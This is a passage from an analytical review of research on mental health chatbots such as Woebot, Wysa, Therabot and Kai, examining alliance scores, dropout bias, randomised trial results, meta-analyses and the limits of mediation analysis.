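The claim of "human-level" bonds comes from comparing these scores with published scores for therapists. Darcy and colleagues compare Woebot's bond score of 3.84 with 4.0 in individual cognitive behavioural therapy and 3.8 in group therapy. Beatty and colleagues use the same two studies for Wysa, and add one of face-to-face therapy for depression (3.6) and one that combined therapy sessions with online treatment (4.1). Neither paper tests the differences statistically.

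The benchmarks for human therapists range from 3.6 to 4.1, so almost any favourable chatbot score looks similar to a therapist's. The therapist studies are also small, with 24 to 88 clients each. The depression study had 24 clients and a standard deviation of 1.0, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the mean of about 3.2 to 4.0. The scores for Woebot and Wysa both fall within that range, but so would the score of a chatbot whose users reported a noticeably weaker bond.

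The group therapy figure comes from 26 people in Jasper and colleagues' trial of treatments for chronic tinnitus, a persistent ringing in the ears. The Woebot, Wysa and Clare papers also take their threshold for a "high" score, 3.45, from that trial. Nobody has shown that tinnitus patients' ratings of a therapist are a sensible standard for depressed people's ratings of an app.

Woebot's users also rated their bond sooner, within five days, while the clients of human therapists did so after two to eight weeks. Darcy and colleagues find the speed of the bond noteworthy. But a score after five days may be a first impression, and a client who has spent two months with a therapist has had many more chances to be disappointed.

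The comparison also depends on using the bond score rather than the overall alliance score. Mostovoy and colleagues give the overall alliance in the individual therapy study as about 3.8, which is higher than Woebot's 3.36 and Wysa's 3.64. Both apps scored highest on the item about mutual respect (4.20 for Woebot and 4.40 for Wysa), which presupposes that software can respect someone. They scored lowest on "I am clearer as to how I might be able to change" (2.53 and 2.92). Five days is a short time to become clearer about how to change, but users are best placed to judge this item.

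Both apps also gave users the questionnaire inside the chat. Woebot's users were therefore telling Woebot itself whether they believed it liked them, which may have led some of them to give higher ratings than they would have on a separate form.

Finally, the people who answered had chosen the app, were still opening it a few days later and were willing to complete a questionnaire. A very large sample doesn't remove this problem. Suppose that the 141,142 eligible Woebot users who are missing from the analysis would have scored the bond at 3.0 on average. The average for everyone would then be 3.17, well below the threshold for a high bond:

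(36,070 × 3.84 + 141,142 × 3.0) ÷ 177,212 ≈ 3.17

The 3.0 is only an assumption, and the missing users may have liked Woebot as much as the others did. Studies of human therapists have a similar bias, because clients who dislike their therapist may leave before anyone surveys them, but we don't know whether the bias is as large as in the chatbot studies. A fair comparison would randomly assign similar people to a chatbot or a therapist, survey them in the same week, and try to reach those who had dropped out.

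### Clare's missing users

The Clare study shows how much user reports can depend on who is missing from the analysis. Of the 527 people in the first survey, 369 enrolled and 348 actively used the chatbot. Schäfer and colleagues could include only 53 of these active users in their four-week analysis and 21 in their eight-week analysis, so 94% were missing from the latter. Some of them may have kept using Clare, since the analysis also required people to complete the questionnaires. Across studies of conversational agents, dropout averages about 22% and ranges from 0% to 83%.

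| Group | 3 to 5 days after starting | Week 4 | Week 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 people in the four-week analysis | 3.20 | 3.40 | |
| 21 people in the eight-week analysis | 2.91 | 3.21 | 3.34 |

If the people who disliked Clare had left, those who stayed should have had higher early scores than the whole group. They had lower ones, at 3.20 and 2.91 compared with the 3.76 in the first report. If we take 3.76 as the average for all 348 active users, we can work out the early score of the 295 who were missing at four weeks:

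(348 × 3.76 − 53 × 3.20) ÷ 295 ≈ 3.86

If 3.76 is instead the average for all 527 people, the average for those who dropped out is 3.82. Either way, the people who dropped out had apparently felt a stronger alliance, by more than 0.6 points, than those who stayed.

This is surprising, but it has several possible explanations. People who were more distressed at the start were more likely to drop out, and some of them may have begun with high hopes. People can also like a chatbot but no longer need it. The €15 payment for completing the survey may have kept some people in the study who cared little for Clare.

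The numbers may also be unreliable. The published table of participants lists 18 people with only a middle-school education among the original 527, but 46 among the 348 active users, who were a subset of the 527. It also lists nobody from Germany in the four-week analysis but three people from Germany in the eight-week analysis, although everyone in the eight-week group should also be in the four-week group. If the researchers made similar errors with the alliance scores, those errors may explain part of the gap between 3.76 and 3.20.

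With so many people missing, we can learn very little about the typical user from the 3.40 average at four weeks. The average for all 348 people would be 1.4 if the 295 missing people had all given Clare the lowest possible score, and 4.8 if they had all given the highest. Neither extreme is likely, but narrowing the range requires assumptions about the missing people.

The rise from 3.20 to 3.40 doesn't have quite the same weakness, because it compares the same 53 people at two times. But it applies only to people who stayed, and it could be chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.01 to 0.42. Over the same period, their use of Clare fell from an average of ten messages in the first week to fewer than three in the fourth. In this small group, those who sent more messages tended to report a weaker alliance, so heavy use, which companies sometimes treat as a sign that people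 value an app, was not a sign of a stronger bond.

### What users mean by a relationship

We can't tell from a bond score of 4 what the user had in mind. Xu (2025), in *The Digital Therapeutic Alliance With Mental Health Chatbots*, explored this with 26 students at the University of Auckland, who used Woebot and Wysa for two weeks each, in random order. They took screenshots of moments that felt emotionally important and discussed them in weekly interviews. Xu declares no conflicts of interest.

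Eighteen students described some bond with at least one of the chatbots. Those with a clear bond said using it was like talking to a friend, a coach or a therapist. Others reported what Xu calls a light bond, describing the chatbot in phrases such as "a friend but not too close" or "a long-distance coach". One student in this group realised only after stopping that they missed Woebot. The eight students who felt no bond with either chatbot used phrases such as "just a tool" and "like a stranger".

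The students' views of each chatbot depended heavily on what they wanted from a conversation. Woebot usually chose the topic and offered ready-made replies, while Wysa waited for the user to begin and let them type freely. One student looked forward to Woebot's new topic each day, but another complained that it "just keeps talking to itself". Wysa's openness suited a student who wanted to share feelings but frustrated one who had little to say. Some wanted different things at different times. One preferred to lead the conversation when feeling low but to follow on ordinary days, and found typing to Wysa too tiring at night.

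Many students also expected care and noticed when it stopped. One felt "looked after" by Woebot and was relieved to hear that it was all right to do nothing. Another found Woebot comforting one day and more like a teacher the next. A student who told Wysa about a bad mood hoped for comfort and suggestions but received a list of hotlines, and stopped feeling a bond with it. Another felt less cared for when they remembered that Wysa was an app whose developer needed good ratings.

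Some students who felt no lasting bond still recalled a moment of connection. One said typing freely to Wysa was "kind of like chatting with a friend". If such a moment came just before an alliance survey, it could produce a high score that would not last. Xu also argues that a light bond is easily disrupted but can be meaningful in itself, not just as a step towards a stronger one. Some students kept using a chatbot they felt only slightly attached to.

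The diary study gives another reason not to rank apps by their survey scores. Wysa scored higher than Woebot in the company surveys, but among students who tried both, more bonded with Woebot. Xu's codes for individual participants show some bond with Woebot in 17 students and with Wysa in nine (the paper's summary table gives slightly higher numbers). A sample of 26 students is too small to establish which app is better at forming bonds. But these students all used both apps, whereas the surveys covered different users, and only the Wysa survey required participants to have symptoms.

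The interviews may have encouraged students to see a relationship. The researchers repeatedly asked, "How would you describe the relationship between you and this chatbot?", which assumes there was one. In the final interviews, they also raised themes from earlier conversations if a student had not mentioned them. The count of 18 out of 26 is therefore less informative than the students' explanations. The participants were also young, and all studied computer science or psychology.

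The study ran from September 2022 to May 2023, when ChatGPT had just appeared. Some students compared Woebot and Wysa with the new generative chatbots and increasingly expected a chatbot to take account of what they had told it before. One student felt that the relationship with Woebot was deepening because it mentioned something from an earlier chat. People who are used to chatbots that do this routinely may need more before they report a bond.

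## Randomised trials of symptoms and wellbeing

People may feel looked after by a chatbot without becoming less depressed. To find out whether chatbots relieve symptoms, researchers randomly assign some people to use one and others to wait, see a therapist or talk to a different chatbot, then compare how the groups' scores change on a symptom questionnaire. Most of the trials below measure depression with the PHQ-9, on which people rate how often they have had each of nine symptoms in the past two weeks, giving a total from 0 to 27. The GAD-7 measures anxiety in the same way, with seven questions and a total from 0 to 21. Researchers often treat a score of 10 or more on either questionnaire as a sign of clinical-level symptoms.

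### Chatbots against no treatment

The first randomised trial of a mental health chatbot tested the original, rule-based Woebot. College students either used it for two weeks or received written information about mental health. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reports that depression improved more among the Woebot users, with a standardised difference of about 0.44. Anxiety did not differ significantly between the groups.

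The first comparable result for a generative chatbot came in 2025. Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth College built Therabot by further training a language model on mental health dialogues curated by experts. They recruited 210 American adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. For four weeks, 106 of them had unlimited access to Therabot and received daily prompts to use it, while the other 104 were on a waiting list. The prompts then stopped, but the first group could keep using Therabot for another four weeks.

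The participants were more unwell than those in many chatbot studies. Of the 210, 142 met the criteria for depression, 116 for generalised anxiety disorder and 89 for a high risk of an eating disorder, so many had more than one problem. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* points out that the last group did not have an established eating disorder. Dartmouth's news release, *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), wrongly describes them as diagnosed with one.

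National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, a commentary by a researcher outside the team, gives the changes in depression on the PHQ-9:

| Time since the start | Therabot | Waiting list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | −6.13 | −2.63 | −3.50 |
| 8 weeks | −7.93 | −4.22 | −3.71 |

Therabot users also improved more on anxiety, with a standardised difference of 0.84 after four weeks (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 1.30), and on worries about their weight (0.82, from 0.26 to 1.37). These are large effects, though the intervals are wide. Both differences were smaller after eight weeks, at 0.79 for anxiety and 0.63 for worries about weight.

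Dartmouth's release leads instead with drops in symptoms of 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for concerns about weight and body image. These percentages include improvement that would have happened without Therabot. On the PHQ-9, people on the waiting list improved by 4.22 points in eight weeks, 53% of Therabot users' 7.93-point improvement. So only about half of the users' improvement can be credited to having the chatbot.

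Jacobson also calls the results comparable to "gold-standard cognitive therapy". The trial had no therapy group, so this comparison relies on studies of other patients. In a more cautious summary, the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, where Heinz and Jacobson both work, calls for trials with an active control and for a comparison with the same amount of in-person therapy.

Participants knew which group they were in and rated their own symptoms. Those given the app used it for an average of six hours and may have answered in the hope that it had worked, while those still waiting for it may have been disappointed. Random assignment can't remove the effect of knowing one's group. It should, however, have spread fairly evenly between the groups the participants who were also receiving medication, psychotherapy or both, about 27% of the total.

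However, only seven people withdrew in eight weeks, a major strength compared with the survey of Clare, in which most users were missing from the later analyses. Almost everyone given Therabot used it, and the average user sent 260 messages on 24 different days. On the 1-to-5 alliance scale, users gave Therabot an average of 3.59 (standard deviation 1.27), which Heinz and colleagues consider similar to what outpatients report about a therapist. It is also almost the same as the 3.64 that users gave the scripted version of Wysa, although the two groups of users differed in many ways.

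### Chatbots against human therapy

*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (2026) reports the largest trial to include a human alternative. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues assigned 995 distressed university students in Israel to one of three groups for 12 weeks. Of these, 336 used Kai, a generative chatbot that combines exercises from several types of therapy with open conversation. Another 331 had weekly group therapy in person, and 328 were on a waiting list.

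Anxiety, measured on the GAD-7, improved more with Kai than with group therapy (by 2.17 points, 95% confidence interval 1.67 to 2.67) or the waiting list (by 2.15 points, 1.65 to 2.65). The two differences are nearly identical because group therapy had no measurable effect on anxiety compared with the waiting list.

*Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026), a second report on the same trial, gives the average scores and lists 977 participants instead of 995.

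| Group | Anxiety before | Anxiety after 12 weeks | Depression before | Depression after 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kai | 7.22 | 6.31 | 7.64 | 6.72 |
| Group therapy | 7.47 | 8.65 | 8.15 | 7.88 |
| Waiting list | 7.50 | 8.66 | 7.91 | 8.90 |

Kai's users became less anxious by 0.91 points, while students in group therapy became more anxious by 1.18 points. More than half of the gap between them therefore comes from the therapy group getting worse:

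1.18 ÷ (0.91 + 1.18) ≈ 0.56

Anxiety rose by the same amount among students on the waiting list, so the therapy probably did not cause the rise. The trial ran from April to October 2025, and Israel's war with Iran in June may have contributed, as may exams. If outside events were making students more anxious, Kai may have mainly protected its users from that effect. That would still be a benefit, but it's different from treating an anxiety disorder, which most of the students didn't appear to have, since only 28% of Kai's users had clinical-level anxiety at the start.

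The group therapy is harder to dismiss because students attended an average of 10.3 of the 12 sessions, and 91% called them helpful. It also helped somewhat with depression, beating the waiting list by 1.25 points. Kai beat the waiting list by 1.99 points in the main report, but its 0.65-point advantage over group therapy in the second report was not significant by the researchers' threshold. Shoshani and colleagues suggest that anxiety changes from hour to hour, and that a chatbot can help at the moment it rises while a weekly group can't. This is plausible but untested. A stronger test of Kai would compare it with individual therapy, or with a group treatment that does reduce anxiety.

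Among students who started with clinical-level anxiety, 52 of 92 Kai users (57%) had dropped below the threshold after 12 weeks, compared with 10 of 96 in group therapy (10%) and 8 of 110 on the waiting list (7%). The waiting-list figure is surprisingly low, because people who score high on one day tend to score closer to average later, even without treatment. On the same waiting list, 54% of those with high scores for post-traumatic stress fell below the threshold for that condition. If more of the waiting list had recovered from anxiety without treatment, the gap between Kai and the waiting list would have been smaller.

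Kai's users also gained more on the WHO-5, a short wellbeing questionnaire. From a starting average of about 53, they gained 5.72 points more than the therapy group and 9.16 more than the waiting list, where scores got worse here too. Kai's exercises include practising gratitude and using personal strengths, so the programme aimed to improve wellbeing as well as symptoms. Post-traumatic stress improved slightly in all three groups, with no difference between them.

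Compared with the waiting list, Kai reduced anxiety by an estimated 2.92 points among students with high loneliness and 1.14 points among those with low loneliness. The lonelier students also wrote about twice as much to Kai. The reported time with Kai, an average of 82 minutes a week, is the number of words divided by 20, so it provides no information beyond the word counts.

Students who reported a stronger alliance with Kai tended to use it more (β = 0.31) and to improve more (β = −0.58, negative because symptoms fell). A β of −0.58 means that a one standard deviation difference in alliance went with a 0.58 standard deviation difference in symptoms, after adjusting for the other variables in the model. Students were not randomly assigned to a stronger or weaker alliance, so these coefficients can't show that the alliance caused the improvement.

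Three months after the programme ended, Kai's advantage on anxiety was 1.58 points over group therapy and 2.01 over the waiting list, but only 64% of participants completed that survey. At week 12, 61% of Kai's users were still active. *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*, in Psychiatric News, reports that the researchers consider the chatbot "likely best suited as an adjunct or early intervention tool".

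The smaller trial *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms* had a similar problem with its human comparison. Young adults received brief online therapy from an AI, the same type of therapy from peer counsellors, or no treatment. Anxiety fell in both treatment groups, but not significantly more than in the untreated group. When the researchers counted only people who finished the programme, the peer counselling group did better than the untreated group. That analysis is less reliable because people who finish may differ from those who don't.

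### Wysa alongside NHS treatment

Students who volunteer for a chatbot trial may be keener on the idea than patients who asked for a therapist. In *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent*, Meinert, Milne-Ives and colleagues (2026) tested Wysa with people accepted by London services for National Health Service talking therapies. Of the 625 people they invited, 99 agreed to take part. The researchers had planned for 480 participants but randomly assigned 76, two thirds to Wysa and one third to a control group, and got final scores from 46.

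After 12 weeks, depression scores on the PHQ-9 fell by 2.62 points with Wysa and by 2.59 points without it. Anxiety scores fell by 2.32 points with Wysa and by 3.71 points without it, a difference that could easily be chance. After adjustment for starting scores, Wysa's users scored 0.28 points higher for depression than the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.8 points lower to 3.4 points higher. The trial found no sign of a benefit, but it couldn't rule out the two-point difference that Meinert and colleagues had considered worth detecting.

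The control group, which the researchers call a waiting list, received an average of 5.9 NHS therapy sessions during the trial, and the Wysa group received 5.7. So the trial mostly tested whether Wysa adds anything to therapy, which is much harder to show than a benefit over waiting. By chance, the Wysa group had also already waited longer, an average of 87 days compared with 43 for the control group.

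Twelve of the 30 people in the Wysa group never used it. Interviews with four participants suggest why others lost interest. All four found the chatbot's conversation limited and repetitive, and its memory inconsistent. One called its tone "very judgement free", but another said that a vulnerable person could take it as sarcasm or criticism. This version of Wysa relied on prepared content, so a generative chatbot might have held participants' attention longer. Even so, the trial shows how much a group's result can depend on people who never open the app.

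### A therapy chatbot against ChatGPT

A therapy chatbot may outperform a waiting list because of its therapeutic method, or simply because people feel better after writing about their problems to something that answers. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*. They assigned 44 adults to ChatMind, a generative chatbot based on solution-focused therapy, which helps people choose small steps towards a goal. Another 60 talked to ordinary ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and 43 only filled in the questionnaires. Both chatbot groups were told to hold nine conversations in three weeks.

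Compared with filling in questionnaires, ChatMind reduced PHQ-9 depression scores by 2.67 points (standardised difference 0.47) and ChatGPT by 2.47 (0.44). Neither chatbot significantly improved anxiety, wellbeing or scores on a second depression measure, which covers how much depression interferes with daily life. The two chatbots did not differ significantly on any measure.

This doesn't establish that ChatMind and ChatGPT work equally well. ChatMind's advantage on the PHQ-9 was 0.19 points, but the confidence interval runs from 2.6 points in its favour to 2.2 points against it. Kuta and colleagues had calculated that 16 people per group could detect a standardised difference of 1.24, a very large effect. A pilot trial of this size would probably miss any realistic difference between two chatbots.

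Dropout adds to the uncertainty, partly because the published figures conflict. According to the text, 28 of the 44 people assigned to ChatMind completed the final survey, but according to the table of participants, only 15 did not drop out. For ChatGPT, the corresponding numbers are 36 and 32 out of 60. People with a more positive attitude to AI were more likely to complete the survey. The researchers also recruited some participants through a wellbeing app that has the same parent company as ChatMind.

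Still, the result shifts the burden of proof. ChatMind has a therapeutic method and a structured session, but only 39% of its users completed all nine sessions, compared with 62% of ChatGPT's. Kuta and colleagues suggest that the fixed format may have put people off, and ChatMind also required a promotional code. They didn't measure perceived empathy or alliance, so we can't tell whether people felt better understood by one chatbot than the other.

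*Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined two British trials of MYLO, a rule-based chatbot that helps people work through a problem. The control groups talked to ELIZA, Weizenbaum's program from 1966. MYLO did not reliably outperform ELIZA. The estimates slightly favoured ELIZA, by 0.17 standard deviations for depression and 0.19 for anxiety, but the intervals ranged from a medium-sized advantage for MYLO to a large one for ELIZA.

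The main trials all used the PHQ-9, so we can compare their depression results. In this table, a negative number means depression improved more with the chatbot than with the comparison.

| Chatbot | Compared with | Length | Difference in PHQ-9 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | Waiting list | 4 weeks | −3.5 |
| ChatMind | Questionnaires only | 3 weeks | −2.7 |
| Kai | Waiting list | 12 weeks | −2.0 |
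| Kai | Group therapy | 12 weeks | −0.7 |
| ChatMind | ChatGPT | 3 weeks | −0.2 |
| Wysa with NHS therapy | NHS therapy | 12 weeks | +0.3 |

The chatbots had their largest advantage over untreated control groups and lost most of it when the control group got some form of help. The trials also differed in their participants, with Therabot's, for example, having more severe depression than Kai's and so more room to improve. But differences between trials can't explain the results within the Kai and ChatMind trials, where the same chatbot users had a much larger advantage over an untreated group than over a treated one.

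Researchers also disagree about how large a change in PHQ-9 score matters. Heinz and colleagues treat a fall of five points as clinically meaningful, Kuta and colleagues use about 3.3, and Meinert and colleagues planned their trial around a difference of two. Therabot users' scores fell by more than five points on average, but their advantage over the waiting-list group was smaller than that. ChatMind's 2.7 points fell short of Kuta and colleagues' threshold but would have met the Wysa trial's target of two.

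### Safety with people watching

In the Therabot trial, trained staff checked the chatbot's replies after it sent them. They stepped in 15 times because of a safety concern, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as one giving medical advice. That is one correction for every eight people who had access. At the same rate, a service with 100,000 users would need about 12,000 corrections:

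13 ÷ 106 × 100,000 ≈ 12,300

The number is only a rough guide, because newer models may make fewer such mistakes and users outside a trial may raise more difficult subjects. But few services could check every conversation as the Dartmouth team did. Heinz says in Dartmouth's release that no generative AI is ready to work entirely on its own in mental health.

According to the news release on EurekAlert!, Kai's software flags signs of acute distress for licensed clinicians to review, and a human support team is available at all hours, so the trial tested the chatbot together with human support.

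In the Wysa trial, four users triggered the app's process for urgent help, and the software flagged suicidal language from a fifth. Meinert and colleagues found no adverse events in patients' records, but they note that the records would show only events that patients or crisis services had reported. Kuta and colleagues also report no safety incidents, and they relied on ChatGPT's built-in protections for the participants who used it.

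These trials also excluded many of the people most at risk of harm. Meinert and colleagues excluded anyone with suicidal thoughts, recent psychosis or a score above 15 for depression or anxiety. Kuta and colleagues excluded people in psychiatric treatment, and the trial of Kai excluded those with severe psychiatric disorders. The trials would probably also miss rare but serious harms, because each chatbot group had at most a few hundred participants.

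### Pooled results for generative chatbots

*Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials of generative AI for mental health, published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in November 2026. Depression fell slightly more with generative AI than in the control groups (standardised difference −0.21, 95% confidence interval −0.41 to −0.02). The difference for anxiety was −0.14 (−0.31 to 0.02), which could be due to chance.

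To turn the result for depression into points on the PHQ-9, we need to assume how widely scores spread. The standard deviation in the Kai trial was 5.16 at the start, which gives:

0.21 × 5.16 ≈ 1.1 points

The interval runs from 0.1 to 2.1 points. The same standardised difference would equal more points in a sample with more varied symptoms, but still only about 1.3 if the standard deviation were 6. A one-point difference is equivalent to a single symptom, such as poor sleep, becoming one step less frequent on the questionnaire's four-step scale. It is well below all three thresholds that the trials used.

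Even this small effect is uncertain. When the reviewers repeated the calculation with a method that better accounts for the limited number of trials and their differing results, the interval ran from −0.46 to 0.04, which includes zero. They rated 14 of the 20 trials at high risk of bias and two at low risk. Few trials followed people for more than three months, and most provided little information on safety.

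Other reviews have found larger effects. Shao and colleagues report −0.41 for depression and −0.44 for anxiety among university students, but these figures come from only three and four comparisons, all with a waiting list or other low-intensity control. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* (Feng, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reports −0.43 for depression and −0.37 for anxiety among people aged 15 to 39. It found more consistent benefits from chatbots that retrieve prepared replies than from generative ones. It also left out trials in which the control group used another chatbot, which may explain part of the gap between its estimates and the newer one.

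The November meta-analysis also found that generative chatbots seemed more empathic than rule-based ones and kept people more engaged. However, they had no advantage in alliance over control conditions that also gave people something to talk to. People can apparently find a generative chatbot more empathic without feeling that they work better with it.

Yesil goes further and argues that health systems may be paying for expensive models when simpler programs do just as well. The evidence doesn't quite support this, because most of the trials are flawed and a failure to show that generative chatbots are better is not evidence that the two kinds are equal. But a health service can't justify replacing a scripted chatbot with a generative one by citing better recovery in these trials.

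### Physical health

Much less of this research concerns physical health, even though many of the empathy ratings in earlier sections came from answers about cancer, skin disease or headaches. Feng and colleagues also looked for trials of health behaviours and found a standardised difference of 0.11 in favour of chatbots (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.19), about a third of the effect on distress. The behaviours included safe sleep habits, quitting smoking, coping with pain, managing stress and practising mindfulness, though the last two are arguably closer to mental health.

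For a behaviour that people either achieve or don't, such as giving up smoking, we can convert the 0.11 into an odds ratio with a standard formula:

odds ratio = e^(0.11 × π ÷ √3) ≈ 1.22

If 10 in 100 smokers would quit without a chatbot, an odds ratio of 1.22 means about 12 in 100 would quit with one. Two extra people in every 100 could be worthwhile for a cheap program that reaches many smokers. But the effect size of 0.11 is an average over very different behaviours, so the effect on smoking alone may be larger or smaller.

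Chatbots also seemed to reduce psychosomatic symptoms (physical complaints linked to distress) by 0.48 standard deviations (0.14 to 0.82). These results don't show whether chatbots help people with diabetes control their blood sugar, get patients to take their tablets or keep discharged patients out of hospital.

Research on empathy is even scarcer in this part of the literature. Feng and colleagues set out to collect the trials' findings on health outcomes, satisfaction, acceptability and usability, but not perceived empathy. The planned study of NAOMI, the weight-loss chatbot, includes the CARE measure but is very small. Bickmore and Picard's 2005 experiment still comes closest to addressing the question, and in it the more empathic version of Laura did not get people to exercise more.

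## Whether perceived empathy causes the improvement

Bickmore and Picard could test whether Laura's empathy mattered because they built one version with it and one without. The trials of Therabot, Kai and Wysa each had only one version of the chatbot. A chatbot may relieve depression by getting people to plan a walk or question a bleak thought. Its users may also feel understood, even if that feeling adds nothing to their recovery. To show that perceived empathy causes improvement, researchers need evidence that users would have improved less if the chatbot had seemed less empathic.

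### How mediation analysis works

When researchers can't vary the empathy directly, they often turn to mediation analysis, a statistical estimate of how much of a treatment's effect runs through an intermediate variable such as alliance. Suppose they randomly assign people to a warm or a plain version of a chatbot. The analysis then has four steps:

1. Measure the total effect, which is how much more people improve with the warm version than with the plain one.
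2. Measure how much the warm version raises alliance. Call this *a*.
3. Among people who used the same version, measure how much more those with a stronger alliance improved. Call this *b*.
4. Multiply *a* by *b* to get the indirect effect, the part that supposedly runs through alliance. Whatever remains is the direct effect.

total effect = (a × b) + direct effect

If the warm version raised alliance by half a point, and each extra point of alliance was associated with two more points of improvement, the indirect effect would be one point of improvement.

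Random assignment lets us interpret the total effect and *a* as causal, but not *b*, because nobody can assign a user to feel a strong alliance. We can interpret *b* as causal only if the researchers have measured and adjusted for everything else that influences both alliance and improvement. The alliance must also come before the improvement, and the questionnaire must measure it reasonably well. Multiplying *a* by *b* also assumes that *b* is the same for both versions.

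### An invented trial with hopeful users

In this imaginary trial, half of the 200 participants are hopeful about treatment and half are doubtful. Hopeful people improve by six points on a depression questionnaire and doubtful people by two, whichever version they use. Within each row of the table, people who rate the alliance highly improve no more than people who rate it lower.

| Version and users | People | Number who rate the alliance high | Average improvement |
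|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, hopeful | 50 | 35 | 6 |
| Plain, doubtful | 50 | 5 | 2 |
| Warm, hopeful | 50 | 45 | 6 |
| Warm, doubtful | 50 | 15 | 2 |

The warm version has no effect on depression, since both groups improve by an average of four points. It does raise the share of high alliance ratings from 40% to 60%, so *a* is 0.20. Among users of the plain version, the 40 people with high ratings improve by an average of 5.5 points and the other 60 by 3.0. With the warm version, the averages are 5.0 and 2.5. In both cases *b* is 2.5, which gives:

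indirect effect = 0.20 × 2.5 = 0.5 points

A researcher would conclude that the warm version reduced depression by half a point through alliance and, because the total effect is zero, would have to conclude that it also increased depression by half a point in some other way. Both conclusions are false and result from not accounting for hope. If the researcher had measured hope and compared only people with the same level of it, *b* would have been zero. But a trusting temperament or a supportive family could bias the result in the same way, and no trial can measure every such factor.

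### Improvement that comes before the alliance

Improvement can also lead patients to rate their alliance with a chatbot more highly. Suppose 100 anxious students start using a chatbot during exams, and after a week they all rate the alliance 3.2 out of 5. For 40 of them, exams end in week six. Their anxiety falls by five points, they give the chatbot some of the credit, and by week 12 they rate the alliance 4.0. The other 60 still have exams, and neither their anxiety nor their ratings change. At week 12, the students who report a stronger alliance are exactly those who improved, but their improvement came before their ratings rose.

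If users rate their alliance with the chatbot higher because they already feel better, ratings from week one would not predict later improvement. Researchers should therefore measure alliance early, along with symptoms in the same week, because some people will already feel better by then. Early measurement doesn't remove the effect of hope, since hopeful users may give higher ratings from the first day.

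### The alliance coefficients in the trial of Kai

Both problems affect the trial of Kai. The abstract by Shoshani and colleagues seems to link alliance both to engagement (0.31) and to symptom improvement (−0.58). ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) describes the model differently. There, alliance predicts engagement (0.31), and engagement predicts improvement (−0.58). The arithmetic supports this version, because ReachMD also gives an indirect effect of −0.18:

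0.31 × (−0.58) ≈ −0.18

A student whose alliance was one standard deviation stronger therefore improved by about 0.18 standard deviations more through greater use, less than a third of what the abstract seems to suggest.

The timing of the ratings is a more serious problem. According to the trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Testing an AI emotional support companion for university students' psychological wellbeing and mental health* (2025), students rated Kai's supportive qualities only once, at three months, when they also completed the final symptom questionnaires. By then they had sent nearly all the messages that the researchers counted as engagement. The ratings therefore can't show whether students felt supported from the start and wrote more as a result, or came to like Kai because they used it a lot or because they felt better.

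Other research on alliance and chatbot use has the same ambiguity. In the survey *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, people with a stronger alliance used their chatbot more often, but not for longer at a time. The researchers do not infer causation. Among the few people who stayed in the study of Clare, heavier users reported a weaker alliance.

Shoshani and colleagues planned to test the path from alliance through engagement to symptoms in advance, as the protocol shows (Reichman University, *Effectiveness of Kai AI Companion for Student Wellbeing*, 2025). This makes it less likely that they tried several paths and published the most favorable one. It can't rule out that hopeful students both rated Kai higher and improved more, or that students felt better first and then rated Kai higher. Students on the waiting list had no chatbot to rate, so this analysis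 covers only Kai's users, and the random assignment doesn't help show what caused their improvement.

*Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* (Dolan, 2026) reports that students rated Kai and the therapists who led the groups as equally warm and professional. If the two sets of ratings are comparable, *a* is close to zero, and perceived warmth can't explain why Kai's users ended up less anxious than the therapy group. Warmth could still matter when combined with something the groups lacked, such as availability at midnight. Dolan also reports that Shoshani is chief psychologist at Kai.ai, the company behind the chatbot, so an independent team should repeat the trial.

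### The same programme with a different engine

Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by changing the chatbot itself. In *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*, Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 81 American adults to a generative version of Woebot and 79 to a rule-based version for two weeks. Both versions asked about the user's mood, confirmed the problem with the user, and offered the same two exercises, challenging negative thoughts and writing down reasons to be grateful. Neither the participants nor the statistician knew who had which version.

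To assess empathic listening, two members of the research team reviewed every exchange in which a user described a problem. Woebot would summarise the problem and ask whether it had understood. For example, when one user reported a stressful day and feeling depressed, it answered that the stress seemed to have left them feeling down, and asked, "Is that right?" The user replied, "pretty much". The team relied on users' own judgement, counting how often they agreed with Woebot's summaries.

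| Measure | Generative | Rule-based |
|---|---|---|
| Users agreed that Woebot had understood | 286 of 292 (98%) | 178 of 258 (69%) |
| Bond after 3 days (1 to 5) | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Bond at the end (1 to 5) | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Satisfaction (8 to 32) | 23.5 | 24.0 |
| Sessions | 10.7 | 12.7 |
| Messages exchanged | 267 | 342 |

The rule-based version misunderstood almost a third of the problems, yet its users ended up with the same average bond and satisfaction. Judging from the published standard deviations, the trial was too small to rule out a difference in bond of about a third of a point in either direction. Still, the result is some evidence against the idea that accurate empathy creates a stronger relationship, and it fits Elliott and colleagues' finding that therapists' empathic reflections had almost no relation to outcomes. Some of the extra messages in the rule-based group may have been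 users correcting Woebot, though Campellone and colleagues did not test this.

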